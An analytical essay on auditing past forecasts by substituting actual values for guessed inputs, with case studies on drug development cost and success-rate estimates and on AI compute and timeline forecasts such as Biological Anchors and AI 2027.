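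An auditor can settle much of the dispute by re-running the old model with the actual values in place of its guesses. Suppose the maker of the $1,000 device assumed a 10% learning rate and a hundredfold rise in production, and so forecast a cost of $497, but production then rose a thousandfold and the cost fell to $220.

| Run | Production | Learning rate | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original forecast | ×100 | 10% | $497 |
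| Re-run with actual production | ×1,000 | 10% | $350 |
| What happened | ×1,000 | 14% | $220 |

The forecast was 2.26 times too high. The wrong production figure accounts for a factor of 1.42, which the modeller can reasonably blame on a policy that nobody had announced. The remaining factor of 1.59 comes from the learning rate, and the scenario's policy assumptions don't excuse it.

Comparing a real model's cost guesses with what happened requires the original equations, the inputs and the assumed production for each year. Only a few of the 40 studies in the 2025 review reported how they had forecast their costs.

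## Comparing drug development guesses with what happened

An auditor can check a forecast of solar panel costs by looking up the actual cost in the forecast year, but checking a guessed drug success rate takes hundreds of candidates, because each one either reaches the market or doesn't. Those results come slowly. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, put the average time from a drug's first human trial to its approval at 96.8 months, or about eight years.

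A model of a drug pipeline usually depends on three numbers set by judgment: the probability of success, the cost of capital and peak sales (the drug's revenue in its best year). Researchers have large records to check the probability of success against, but much less evidence on the other two.

### Published success rates

DiMasi and colleagues studied 1,442 drugs that the 50 largest companies had developed themselves and first tested in people between 1995 and 2007. They estimated that 11.8% would reach the market. Their previous study, of drugs first tested between 1983 and 1994, had found 21.5%. A modeller who used the older rate for the newer drugs would have overestimated their success rate by a factor of 1.8. DiMasi and colleagues re-ran the older study with the newer success rate, changing nothing else, and the estimated cost of an approved drug rose from $1,044 million to $1,643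 million.

The 11.8% estimate is itself partly a forecast. By the end of 2013, regulators had approved 103 of the 1,442 drugs, or 7.1%, and another 182 were still counted as in development. The estimate implies that about 68 of those 182 would succeed. It applies the usual success rates to them, although all had been in development for at least six years and companies may have effectively abandoned some.

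Wong, Siah and Lo used a much larger database and found 13.8% in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2018). In 2021 BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade group, published 7.9%. The newest rates differ as much as the older ones. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives 6.7%, while Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues found 14.3% in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (2025).

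| Source | Phase 1 to approval | Sample | Period | One attempt is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiMasi and colleagues | 11.8% | 50 largest companies | first tested 1995–2007 | a drug |
| Wong and colleagues, following each path | 13.8% | whole industry | 2000–2015 | a drug for one disease |
| Wong and colleagues, multiplying phases | 6.9% | the same | the same | the same |
| Wong and colleagues, lead diseases only | 21.6% | whole industry | 2000–2015 | a drug for its lead disease |
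| BIO | 7.9% | 1,779 companies | 2011–2020 | a drug programme |
| Norstella | 6.7% | whole industry | 2014–2023 | a drug programme |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 14.3% | 18 large companies | 2006–2022 | a drug |

The choice of success rate greatly affects the estimated cost per approval. DiMasi and colleagues estimate that companies spend an average of $114 million on trials per candidate, counting the ones that drop out early. Dividing that by a success rate of 11.8% gives $965 million per approval. A rate of 6.7% gives $1,704 million, and 14.3% gives $799 million. These figures overstate the difference somewhat, because a lower success rate usually means that fewer candidates reach the expensive last phase.

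### Why the rates differ

Much of the disagreement over success rates comes from whether researchers count drugs or count each drug and disease separately. If a company tests one drug against ten cancers and wins approval for one, the success rate is 100% by the first method and 10% by the second. For cancer, Wong and colleagues found a rate of 3.4% when they counted every disease a drug was tested against and 11.4% when they counted only its lead disease.

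Their two rates for the same data, 13.8% and 6.9%, differ because trial records have gaps. Take 100 programmes in phase 1, of which 40 go on to phase 2, 20 to phase 3 and 10 to approval. Following each programme to its end gives 10%. Now suppose the database has no phase 2 record for 10 of the 20 that reached phase 3. Multiplying the rates for each phase then gives:

30/100 × 10/30 × 10/20 = 5%

Wong and colleagues fill the gaps by assuming that a drug with a phase 3 trial must have passed phase 2. This is sensible, but it recovers missing trials only for programmes that reached a later phase. Programmes that failed in an unreported phase 1 trial are never counted, so the estimated success rate of 13.8% is probably a little high.

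An audit also needs a rule for when to count a programme as dropped, since companies often stop work without announcing it. Wong and colleagues count a programme as dropped if nothing follows within 360 days of the end of phase 1, 540 days for phase 2 or 900 days for phase 3. Under this rule, a programme counts as a failure if the company pauses for 13 months after phase 1 to raise money.

Schuhmacher and colleagues avoid both problems by dividing the number of new drugs each company got approved by the number it had in trials. Their 14.3% is the average of 18 company rates, so Novo Nordisk, with 29 drugs, counts as much as Pfizer, with 234. Pooling all the drugs gives 274 approvals out of 2,092, or 13.1%. Large companies also buy many of their drugs from smaller ones, often after early trials have gone well, and the sellers' failures may not appear in the buyers' totals. Schuhmacher and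 colleagues suggest 14.3% as a benchmark for the whole industry, but it seems a poor guess for a start-up with one untested molecule.

It is harder to tell whether success is becoming rarer. Norstella reports that phase 1 success rates fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40%, and suggests that companies now use biological markers to stop weak drugs sooner and are taking on harder diseases. Better reporting of failures could also explain some of the decline. IQVIA (2026), a health data company, finds that industry-wide success rates are holding steady. *Need for NAMs*, a 2026 review, collected failure rates for 60 periods since 1963 from 25 publications, but the periods overlap and the samples range from 58 to 21,143 compounds, so a trend line through them would reflect changes in counting as well as changes in medicine.

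### An error that travelled

An auditor could have found a mistake in the original tables of Wong and colleagues with arithmetic alone. The tables gave the chance of approval from the start of phase 2 as 6.7% for cancer, 27.3% for everything else and 35.1% overall, but an overall rate can't be higher than both of its parts. Weighting the two rates by the number of programmes, 6,533 and 14,647, gives 20.9%.

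In November 2018, Wong, Siah and Lo's *Corrigendum* attributed errors in the phase 2 and phase 3 figures to a formatting problem in Excel. Sixteen months later, Wouters, McKee and Luyten's *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine* still used the incorrect figure of 35.1% from the original table to calculate the cost of failed trials. The journal corrected the paper in September 2022, replacing 35.1% with 21.0%. That change alone raised the median estimate of the cost of a new drug by 16%, from $985 million to $1,142 million.

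### Forecasts for single trials

An average success rate is a starting point for estimating a particular drug's chances, but the people developing the drug usually think they can estimate them more accurately. Benjamin, Kimmelman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*. They asked the lead investigators of newly registered trials for the probability that the trial would meet its main goal, recruit enough patients and finish on time. About 740 replied, roughly one in six of those asked.

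The researchers graded the answers with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and a 90% forecast for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81.

The investigators scored 0.25 on the main goal, no better than always answering 50%. They did worse on recruitment (0.38) and much worse on finishing on time (0.52). Their forecasts were too high for all three. But they had some idea which trials would work. For a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, they had given the successful one the higher probability about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

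Outside experts showed the opposite pattern. In a 2021 study by Benjamin, Kimmelman and others, 137 cancer specialists forecast the results of trials in their own field. On average they gave the trials a 34% chance of success, and 40% succeeded, so they estimated the overall rate quite well. But they could barely tell which trials would succeed, scoring 52% compared with the investigators' 76%.

An auditor could therefore keep an investigator's ranking of several projects but reset the average to the published rate for that disease and phase. For example, if a company gives its three phase 2 drugs chances of 80%, 60% and 50%, and such drugs normally pass 30% of the time, halving all three estimates lowers their average to about 32% and keeps their order. Halving is crude, and the survey's low response rate leaves some doubt about how typical these investigators were, but it still seems better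 than accepting the company's figures.

The statistical model in Lo, Siah and Wong (2019), *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals*, scored 78% on the same ranking measure for drugs in phase 2 and 81% for drugs in phase 3. It was tested on past drugs with known outcomes and predicted approval instead of the result of one trial, so its small advantage over investigators may not mean much.

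### Drugs that AI helped to find

Companies that use AI to design drugs often argue that historical success rates don't apply to them. IQVIA found that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed phase 1 in the most recent three years. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, describes an analysis of a small, non-random sample of molecules from AI-focused companies. These molecules passed phase 1 about 80% to 90% of the time but passed phase 2 only about 40% of the time, which is close to the historical rate.

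Phase 1 mostly tests whether a drug is safe and behaves well in the body, and phase 2 tests whether it treats the disease. The figures suggest that AI has improved the molecules more than the choice of targets. In the small drug model with the wait included, raising phase 1 success from 0.5 to 0.85 cuts the cost of an approval from $1,011 million to about $894 million. A smaller increase in phase 2 success, from 0.3 to 0.4, cuts it to $853 million. A modeller who raises every phase's success rate because of good phase 1 results would be guessing about phase 2, where the evidence is weakest and the model is most sensitive.

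### How much of the $2.6 billion is the cost of waiting

The best-known number in drug development is DiMasi and colleagues' estimate of $2,558 million for one approved drug, in 2013 dollars. Companies spend $1,395 million of that. The other $1,163 million, or 45%, is the cost of capital, calculated at 10.5% a year after inflation.

The researchers based the rate on a standard finance formula, which assumes that investors expect the return on safe government bonds plus a premium for holding shares that rise and fall with the market. This gave 11.1% for 1994, 11.8% for 2000, 10.8% for 2005 and 9.4% for 2010, and they took roughly the middle of the range. The two ends of the range give estimates of about $2.4 billion and $2.8 billion, so the choice of rate within it matters less than the decision to count waiting at all.

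Some critics reject that decision. The physician Marcia Angell argued that drug companies have to spend money on research if they want to be in the business, so the spending isn't an investment with alternatives. DiMasi and colleagues reply that it plainly is an investment, and that anyone who disagrees can use their figure for cash spending. Their reply is convincing for a private company, whose shareholders could put their money into something else. It doesn't settle which rate a government should use to estimate what a public drug programme would cost. DiMasi and colleagues accept that a lower, social rate would suit publicly funded work. At 3%, their table gives $1,653 million. (Their text gives $1,561 million, which is the table's figure for 2%.)

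The method accounts for failed drugs and also uses a rate well above that of safe bonds, but in principle this doesn't count risk twice. The premium in the finance formula covers only risk that moves with the whole stock market, and whether a molecule works has little to do with share prices.

Wouters and colleagues used the same 10.5% and got a much lower total from public data. They used company filings with the financial regulator to find research spending for 63 of the 355 drugs that American regulators approved from 2009 to 2018. All figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

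| Cost of capital | DiMasi and colleagues, mean (2013 dollars) | Wouters and colleagues, mean (2018 dollars) | Wouters and colleagues, median (2018 dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1,395 | 1,032 | 770 |
| 7% | 2,082 | 1,352 | 998 |
| 10.5% | 2,558 | 1,559 | 1,142 |

Wouters and colleagues estimated a mean cost of $1.6 billion per new drug in 2018 dollars, against $2.8 billion from DiMasi and colleagues. Without any cost of capital, the figures are about $1.0 billion and $1.5 billion. People often compare the $1.1 billion median from Wouters and colleagues with the $2.6 billion mean from DiMasi and colleagues, which makes the gap look larger because a few very expensive drugs pull a mean up.

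### The guess about early research

Most of the remaining disagreement is about what companies spend before human trials. Companies rarely assign early laboratory work to one drug, so DiMasi and colleagues used ten companies' yearly totals. They compared spending on early research with spending on trials five years later and estimated that early research made up 30.8% of the two combined. With trial costs of $965 million, that implies $430 million for early research. Companies wait longest for a return on this money, so at 10.5% a year the $430 million grows to $1,098 million, or 43% of the headline estimate.

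*The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs* (Love, 2016), a critique from a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, calls this share "just an assumption". That goes too far, because the share comes from spending records, and using a lag of four or six years changes the $430 million by less than 9%. Love is right that the researchers had no early spending figures for individual drugs and applied the same share to every drug, including any whose early research a government had paid for.

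Wouters and colleagues had direct data on early spending for 19 products, where it made up a median of 9.6% of the total. Companies probably underreport this spending, because they often don't assign costs to a drug until it has a name. When the researchers applied the borrowed 43% share to all 63 drugs, their mean cost estimate rose from $1.6 billion to $2.6 billion, close to the $2.8 billion of DiMasi and colleagues. The choice of share could therefore explain most of the gap, but the samples also differ. The 63 drugs came mainly from smaller companies, and about half were for rare diseases, which often need smaller trials.

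The trial costs are harder to check. Ten companies gave them to DiMasi and colleagues in confidence, and Love wrote that the researchers had refused to reveal the number of patients or the cost per patient. He cited an industry-funded estimate of $36,500 per patient. At that price, the study's average of $339 million for a drug that goes through all three phases would pay for about 9,300 patients, and regulators approve many drugs after trials with far fewer. The $339 million includes long-term animal tests, which might account for part of the difference.

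DiMasi and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, all of which gave estimates between $1.9 billion and $3.2 billion. The mean from Wouters and colleagues, in the same dollars, is about $1.45 billion, below that range. The simulations varied the parameters only by their sampling error, meaning how much they might have changed with a different sample of drugs. They could not show the effect of choosing different companies or counting early research differently, and those choices changed the estimate more.

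### Peak sales

Financial analysts publish sales forecasts for drugs that are about to launch, so an auditor can score them later. In *Pharmaceutical forecasting: throwing darts?*, Cha, Rifai and Sarraf (2013), consultants at McKinsey, scored analysts' average forecasts from 2002 to 2011 for about 260 drugs. More than 60% of the forecasts missed the drug's actual peak sales by over 40%. Six years after launch, the forecasts were still off by about 45%.

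These are averages across several analysts, which should cancel out some individual mistakes, but the analysts follow the same companies and read the same trial results, so they probably make many of the same errors. The sample also leaves out drugs that never reached the market. A forecaster valuing a phase 1 drug has less information than an analyst a year before launch, so 40% probably underestimates the error in an early model.

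Economists sometimes avoid sales forecasts by working out a drug's value from share prices. If investors thought approval had probability p, the company's value should jump on the day of approval by the remaining share of the drug's value:

value of the approved drug = jump ÷ (1 − p)

Inferring a drug's value from the jump in its maker's market value at approval replaces one guess with another, because the result depends on the assumed chance of approval. Suppose the jump is $100 million. Wouters and colleagues use an 83% chance of approval once a company has applied, which makes the drug worth about $590 million. Norstella gives 92%, which makes it worth $1,250 million. The drug's value is the jump divided by the chance of rejection, which is so small at that stage that a small error in it can double the result.

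### The drug price law and a disputed response

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, negotiate the prices of some top-selling drugs. Lower prices mean less revenue, so anyone modelling the law's effect on new medicines has to guess how much companies will reduce the number they develop.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of laws for Congress, simulates companies' decisions. At each phase, a simulated company compares the cost of the next trials with the revenue it expects if the drug succeeds, and drops the drug if the revenue is too low. The CBO estimated that the law would prevent about 13 of roughly 1,300 new drugs over 30 years, with one lost in the first decade, five in the second and seven in the third.

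The economist Tomas Philipson and Troy Durie, both then at the University of Chicago, had estimated in November 2021 that an earlier version of the bill would prevent 135 new drugs by 2039. This is about seven a year, against fewer than one every two years in the CBO's estimate. Their calculation has two main steps. They estimated that the bill would cut companies' revenue by 12%, and took from earlier studies a response of about 1.5% less research spending for every 1% of lost revenue:

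12% × 1.54 = 18.5% less research spending

They then converted the lost spending into lost drugs. If the number of new drugs fell by 0.5% for every 1% drop in spending, the same calculation would give about 44 lost drugs, so this one guess could account for a factor of three in the estimate.

The rest of the gap comes from how the models treat the lost revenue. In the CBO's simulation, the price cuts fall mostly on drugs with very high expected sales, most of which would be worth developing even at a lower price. Companies in the simulation also finish most of the expensive trials they have already started. Philipson and Durie apply an average response to all revenue, so a dollar lost on a best-seller reduces research as much as any other dollar. Their approach makes more sense if companies pay for research mainly out of current income, while the CBO's makes more sense if investors will fund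 any drug that looks profitable. Both assumptions are probably partly true, especially for small companies that find it hard to borrow. The two estimates also cover different versions of the bill, which Congress changed before passing.

Neither estimate counts new uses for drugs already on the market. Schuhmacher and colleagues expect the law to make companies less interested in developing them. A drug's price becomes open to negotiation a fixed number of years after the drug's first approval, so a late new use has little time to earn money at the full price.

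The evidence so far favors the CBO's estimate, but only weakly. The first negotiated prices took effect in January 2026. IQVIA's report from that year describes funding for drug development as well above its level before the pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of almost a fifth, although spending might have been higher still without the law. Counting new drugs won't help for years, because a drug approved in 2026 typically entered human trials around 2018. The CBO's first prediction, one fewer drug in ten years, is too small to detect because approvals vary so much from year to year. American regulators approved 37 new drugs in 2022 and 55 in 2023.

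## Comparing AI compute guesses with what happened

An auditor can't yet score the dates in the best-known AI forecasts, because nobody has built the system they predict. But the forecasts also contain guesses about spending, chip prices and algorithms. These quantities changed so fast after 2020 that a few years of data are enough to check the guesses.

### How the Biological Anchors report reached the 2050s

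In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report became known as Biological Anchors, or Bio Anchors, because it uses the computation that living things perform as a guide to how much an AI would need. The method is the small AI model with more parts:

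1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Estimate how fast better algorithms reduce that number.
3. Estimate how fast the price of computation falls. Cotra assumed that it halves every 2.5 years.
4. Estimate how much anyone would pay for one training run. She assumed $1 billion in 2025, then a doubling every two years until the cost reaches about 1% of a large country's economy.
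5. Find the year in which the affordable number of operations passes the number needed.

For step 1, Cotra took a weighted average of six guesses:

| Anchor | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| What a human brain computes while growing up | 5% |
| Training a brain-sized network on tasks that take seconds | 20% |
| The same, with tasks of medium length | 30% |
| The same, with tasks that take up to years | 15% |
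| Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Everything that all animal brains computed during evolution | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these would be enough. The evolution anchor counts only nematodes, because other animals add a negligible amount to the total.

GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. Cotra's central estimate was roughly twelve factors of ten higher, the same gap as in the small model. Her median arrival date was about 2052, and she gave a 10% chance of arrival before about 2032.

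### A growth rate from one study of image classifiers

On step 2, Cotra wrote that of the four main parts of her model, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the 2012 system, and counted the operations this took. The 2019 system needed 1/44 as many operations as AlexNet. The number had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7x a year.

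Cotra also had evidence that software for a standard type of planning problem had halved its computing time every 13 months for two decades. From a colleague's summary, she knew of a 2013 review that put the halving time in six other fields between 13 and 36 months.

She then chose slower progress than the evidence suggested, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, or growth of about 1.2x to 1.4x a year. She argued that researchers could optimise for a narrow test like image recognition, but not for a transformative system that didn't exist. Such a system might also need progress on several separate problems at once. She expected many readers to want to change these assumptions, some in the other direction.

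Her argument was sensible, but the error was in the opposite direction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later estimated that the efficiency of training algorithms grows about 3.0x a year, which halves the compute needed for the same performance in less than eight months. Scott Alexander offers an explanation in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his 2026 review of the report on Astral Codex Ten. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and researchers had already found most of the savings on that task, while the most advanced systems still had plenty of room to improve.

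Cotra's choice of study contributed more to the error than her adjustment of its result. Using the study's 1.7x unchanged would have closed only about a third of the gap between 1.3x and 3.0x on a log scale. The study measured its own task well enough, but it was the wrong task, so in the NUSAP scheme the number should have scored low for proxy, whatever its score for empirical basis.

Epoch's 3.0x figure also depends on judgement. Some critics think it mixes up making existing systems cheaper to run with making larger new ones better, which would make it too high.

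### Which inputs were close

| Input | Cotra's guess | Later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | about $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3x a year | 1.35x to 1.6x a year |
| Length of training runs | not in the model | growing |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.2x to 1.4x a year | 3.0x a year |

The figures on the right come from Epoch. Cotra's hardware guess was slightly low. If GPT-4.5 was the most expensive single training run, her spending guess was 2.5 times too high. But predicting a billion-dollar run was bold in 2020, when GPT-3 had probably cost a few million dollars. Alexander reasonably counts both guesses as close.

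### Re-running the small model

Alexander compares the old forecasts, in which effective compute grows 3.6x a year, with Epoch's data, in which it grows 10.7x. The small AI model already used 3.6x, or 1.8 years per factor of ten, so only its growth rate has to change to match the data. At 10.7x, each factor of ten takes 0.97 years.

An auditor can also test the two parts of the growth separately. If the old 3.6x included 1.3x from algorithms, the other 2.8x came from physical compute, the number of operations. Epoch's figure for physical compute alone is also 3.6x.

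| Physical compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years for twelve factors of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8x | 1.3x | 3.6x | 21.6 |
| 3.6x | 1.3x | 4.7x | 17.9 |
| 2.8x | 3.0x | 8.3x | 13.1 |
| 3.6x | 3.0x | 10.7x | 11.7 |

Correcting the algorithms parameter alone removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years. This supports Alexander's claim that fixing one parameter would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to what people now expect.

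The re-run checks only the pace of growth. The total of twelve factors of ten is as much a guess as it was in 2020, and no later measurement has replaced it. At 10.7x a year, covering all twelve takes 11.7 years, or until about 2032 counting from 2020. At that pace, the world had covered about half of them by late 2026.

### A re-run that needed a new guess

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that extended Cotra's. In his model, AI speeds up AI research and attracts more investment as it automates more tasks. With its central settings, the model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. In 2025 John Crox re-ran it with newer data. Alexander reports the result as 2030 and attributes it to Epoch's numbers, but Crox's own account is less straightforward.

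Crox made two changes. He raised the growth of effective compute to Epoch's figures, and he raised the estimate of how much AI could already do. He put the share of AI research tasks that the systems of late 2024 could automate at 2.5%. His results for each combination were:

| Change | Date of full automation |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2040 |
| Growth figures only | late 2034 |
| Automated share only | 2032 |
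| Both | late 2028 |

The growth figures alone moved the date by about five years. The rest of the shift depended on the 2.5% figure, which nobody had measured. The changes move the date by a total of about 13 years when applied separately but only about 11 when applied together, because faster growth saves less time over a shorter distance. His headline date of 2030 is an average over central, aggressive and conservative scenarios.

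The 2.5% matters so much because the model uses it to calculate how much more compute full automation would take. Davidson guessed that going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Crox estimated that current systems had used about 10^27 effective operations, placed them at 2.5% on Davidson's curve, and read off a requirement of 2 × 10^32. Davidson's requirement was 10^36, which is 5,000 times as much. The new requirement therefore combines Crox's guess about the present with Davidson's guess about the shape of the curve.

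Crox admitted that the share was "hard to ground empirically". He cited a METR test in which AI matched researchers who had worked for about four hours, and interviews in which researchers expected coding to drive automation, but neither gives a percentage. He also checked whether 1% was plausible by asking what a researcher earning $500,000 a year would pay for AI tools. He thought $500 a month was probably too low, which is already 1.2% of the researcher's pay. This check is a decent way to catch a wild guess, but it can't distinguish 2.5% from 1% or 5%.

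He reported that the results were fairly robust for automated shares between 1% and 10%, but that a share of 0.25% or 15% would change them a lot. An auditor should describe his result as a partial re-run. A re-run is supposed to replace guesses with later estimates, and his did so for the growth figures. For the automated share, it replaced one judgement with another, made by someone who already knew how impressive the new systems were.

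### Two versions of the growth figures

Crox gives the old and new growth of effective compute as about 2.5x and 12x a year, and Alexander gives 3.6x and 10.7x. Both new figures use 3x for algorithms and differ only on physical compute, where Crox uses at least 4x and Alexander 3.6x. Epoch's published components give a lower total than its headline figure of 4.6x. Spending grows 2.6x a year, and computation per dollar grows 1.35x or 1.6x depending on the years measured, which gives 3.5x or 4.2x. Longer training runs could explain some of the difference. In the small model, using 12x instead of 10.7x brings the date forward by only about half a year.

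The difference between the old figures matters more, because 2.5x gives 30 years and 3.6x gives 21.6. Davidson's settings support 2.5x. World output grew 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips grew 19%, and the share of chips used for training grew about 55%, which multiply to 1.9x. Software added about 1.24x, for a total of 2.4x before any gains in hardware. Cotra's stated inputs also give about 2.4x after 2025, when spending grows 1.4x a year, computation per dollar grows 1.3x and algorithms improve about 1.3x.

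Alexander's 3.6x probably describes only the early years, when Cotra expected spending to jump. The small model gives a date of about 2042 at that rate and about 2050 at 2.5x, and 2050 is much closer to her forecast. Her forecast of compute growth was therefore further off than his comparison suggests, because effective compute grew tenfold about every year instead of every two and a half years.

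Davidson's model also contained a cap that slowed the growth of physical compute to about 25% a year once training used 10% of the world's chips, around 2029. Like the growth limits in energy models, the cap had little effect in the early years and a large effect later.

### What the critics caught

Marius Hobbhahn, now at the safety organisation Apollo Research, objected in 2022 that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used fixed values for the key growth rates instead of ranges. He also guessed that algorithms improve faster, with a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years, and put the median date at 2036. He was right that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra assumed, but even with two more years of data, his halving time was about twice as long as Epoch's.

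Ranges alone would not have saved the forecast. These are the results from the small model when the halving time for algorithms varies and physical compute keeps growing 2.8x a year:

| Halving time for algorithms | Source | Years to target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 3.5 years | Cotra's own values | 20.3 to 22.7 |
| 13 to 36 months | all the evidence she cited | 16.7 to 22.1 |
| 7.6 months | Epoch's later estimate | 13.1 |

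The parameter looks unimportant with her own values, but it matters with a range that covers all her evidence. The true value was outside even that range. The main benefit of a sensitivity analysis with the wider range would have been that it might have led her to spend more time on the topic.

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the report depended on the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that AI seems likely to arrive before this one fails. Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. He was right that the model depended on one or two weakly supported numbers, but he emphasized the wrong one.

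Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected Cotra's method because he thought the anchors had no real connection to how AI would be built and that new techniques would make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that if current methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones sooner. He therefore expected AI to arrive earlier than Cotra did.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander credits Yudkowsky with the conclusion but not the mechanism. As of early 2026, Alexander sees no new technique on the scale Yudkowsky predicted. The biggest change he finds is the arrival in 2024 of systems that use much more computation while answering, which he considers too small to explain the error. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that this is exactly the kind of surprise he meant. The disagreement is hard to settle because Yudkowsky never said how large a surprise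 would have to be.

Alexander also defends the anchors by pointing out that the highest and lowest cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the date. The odd anchors therefore did little harm, but the plausible one could still be wrong. If the requirement were off by a factor of 1,000, the date at the actual pace would move by about three years, whereas the error in growth moved it by ten or more. The requirement was arguably a wilder guess than the growth rate, but Cotra's date was less sensitive to it.

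### How closely AI 2027 matches events

Forecasts with nearer dates can be scored sooner. The AI 2027 scenario, whose growth curve had a built-in end date, made dozens of specific predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* by comparing the speed of real progress with the speed they had predicted. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted speed, and a July update raised the figure to about 75%.

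The accuracy of the predictions varied a lot between measures. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the prediction was a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Other forecasters' survey predictions for that test were also too high. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph that had publicised it.

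The overall figure also depends on how they averaged. Averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%, while individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They published the alternatives and prefer the category average, but using 84% would move the predicted date of superintelligence a good deal earlier.

AI 2027 described AI going from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between about August 2027 and late 2028. Both calculations assume the ratio stays constant, although progress speeds up in the scenario.

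A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, not from how useful AI was. The group's own estimate of how much AI speeds up software research, the measure closest to the scenario's central claim, was only 17% of the prediction. An AI 2027 author replied that revenue, which does reflect usefulness, had since passed the predicted level. The research figure was low partly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of the early-2025 speed-up, so their estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their original estimate for its start.

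### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with events up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders somewhat overestimated its speed, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18.

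| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April |
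| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd admits to his own misses, including the 7% chance he had given AI of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Three of his formal forecasts were inside his ranges, and two were far too low. A well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about 8% of the time if those were 90% ranges, and about 26% of the time if they were 80% ranges. Five questions can't show much, and some of them cover years that haven't ended. The direction of the errors across all the groups is more convincing, although the errors aren't independent because every question depends on AI progress.

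The record has exceptions. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, now looks too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment so far. Companies also try harder to improve benchmark scores than any other aspect of AI.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, when a rise from 2% to 4% is a similar amount of progress to a rise from 10% to 20%.

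In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January 2026 guess that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best system then managed about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she guessed higher in case the recent faster trend continued. By early March a new system had reached about 12 hours, with a wide 95% interval (5.3 to 66 hours) because the test had few tasks that long.

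The recent trend is not always a reliable guide. Wind experts surveyed in 2020 treated a sudden drop in costs as a one-off, and offshore costs did partly rebound. Giving substantial probability to both the recent trend and the earlier one, instead of choosing a value between them, would at least have kept the actual outcome inside the range.

### The revisions of April 2026

The AI Futures Project updates its parameters every few months and publishes most of the reasons, so an auditor can see which kind of evidence moves its forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

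Two inputs account for much of this. After METR revised its measurements and tested new systems, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of AI's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him.

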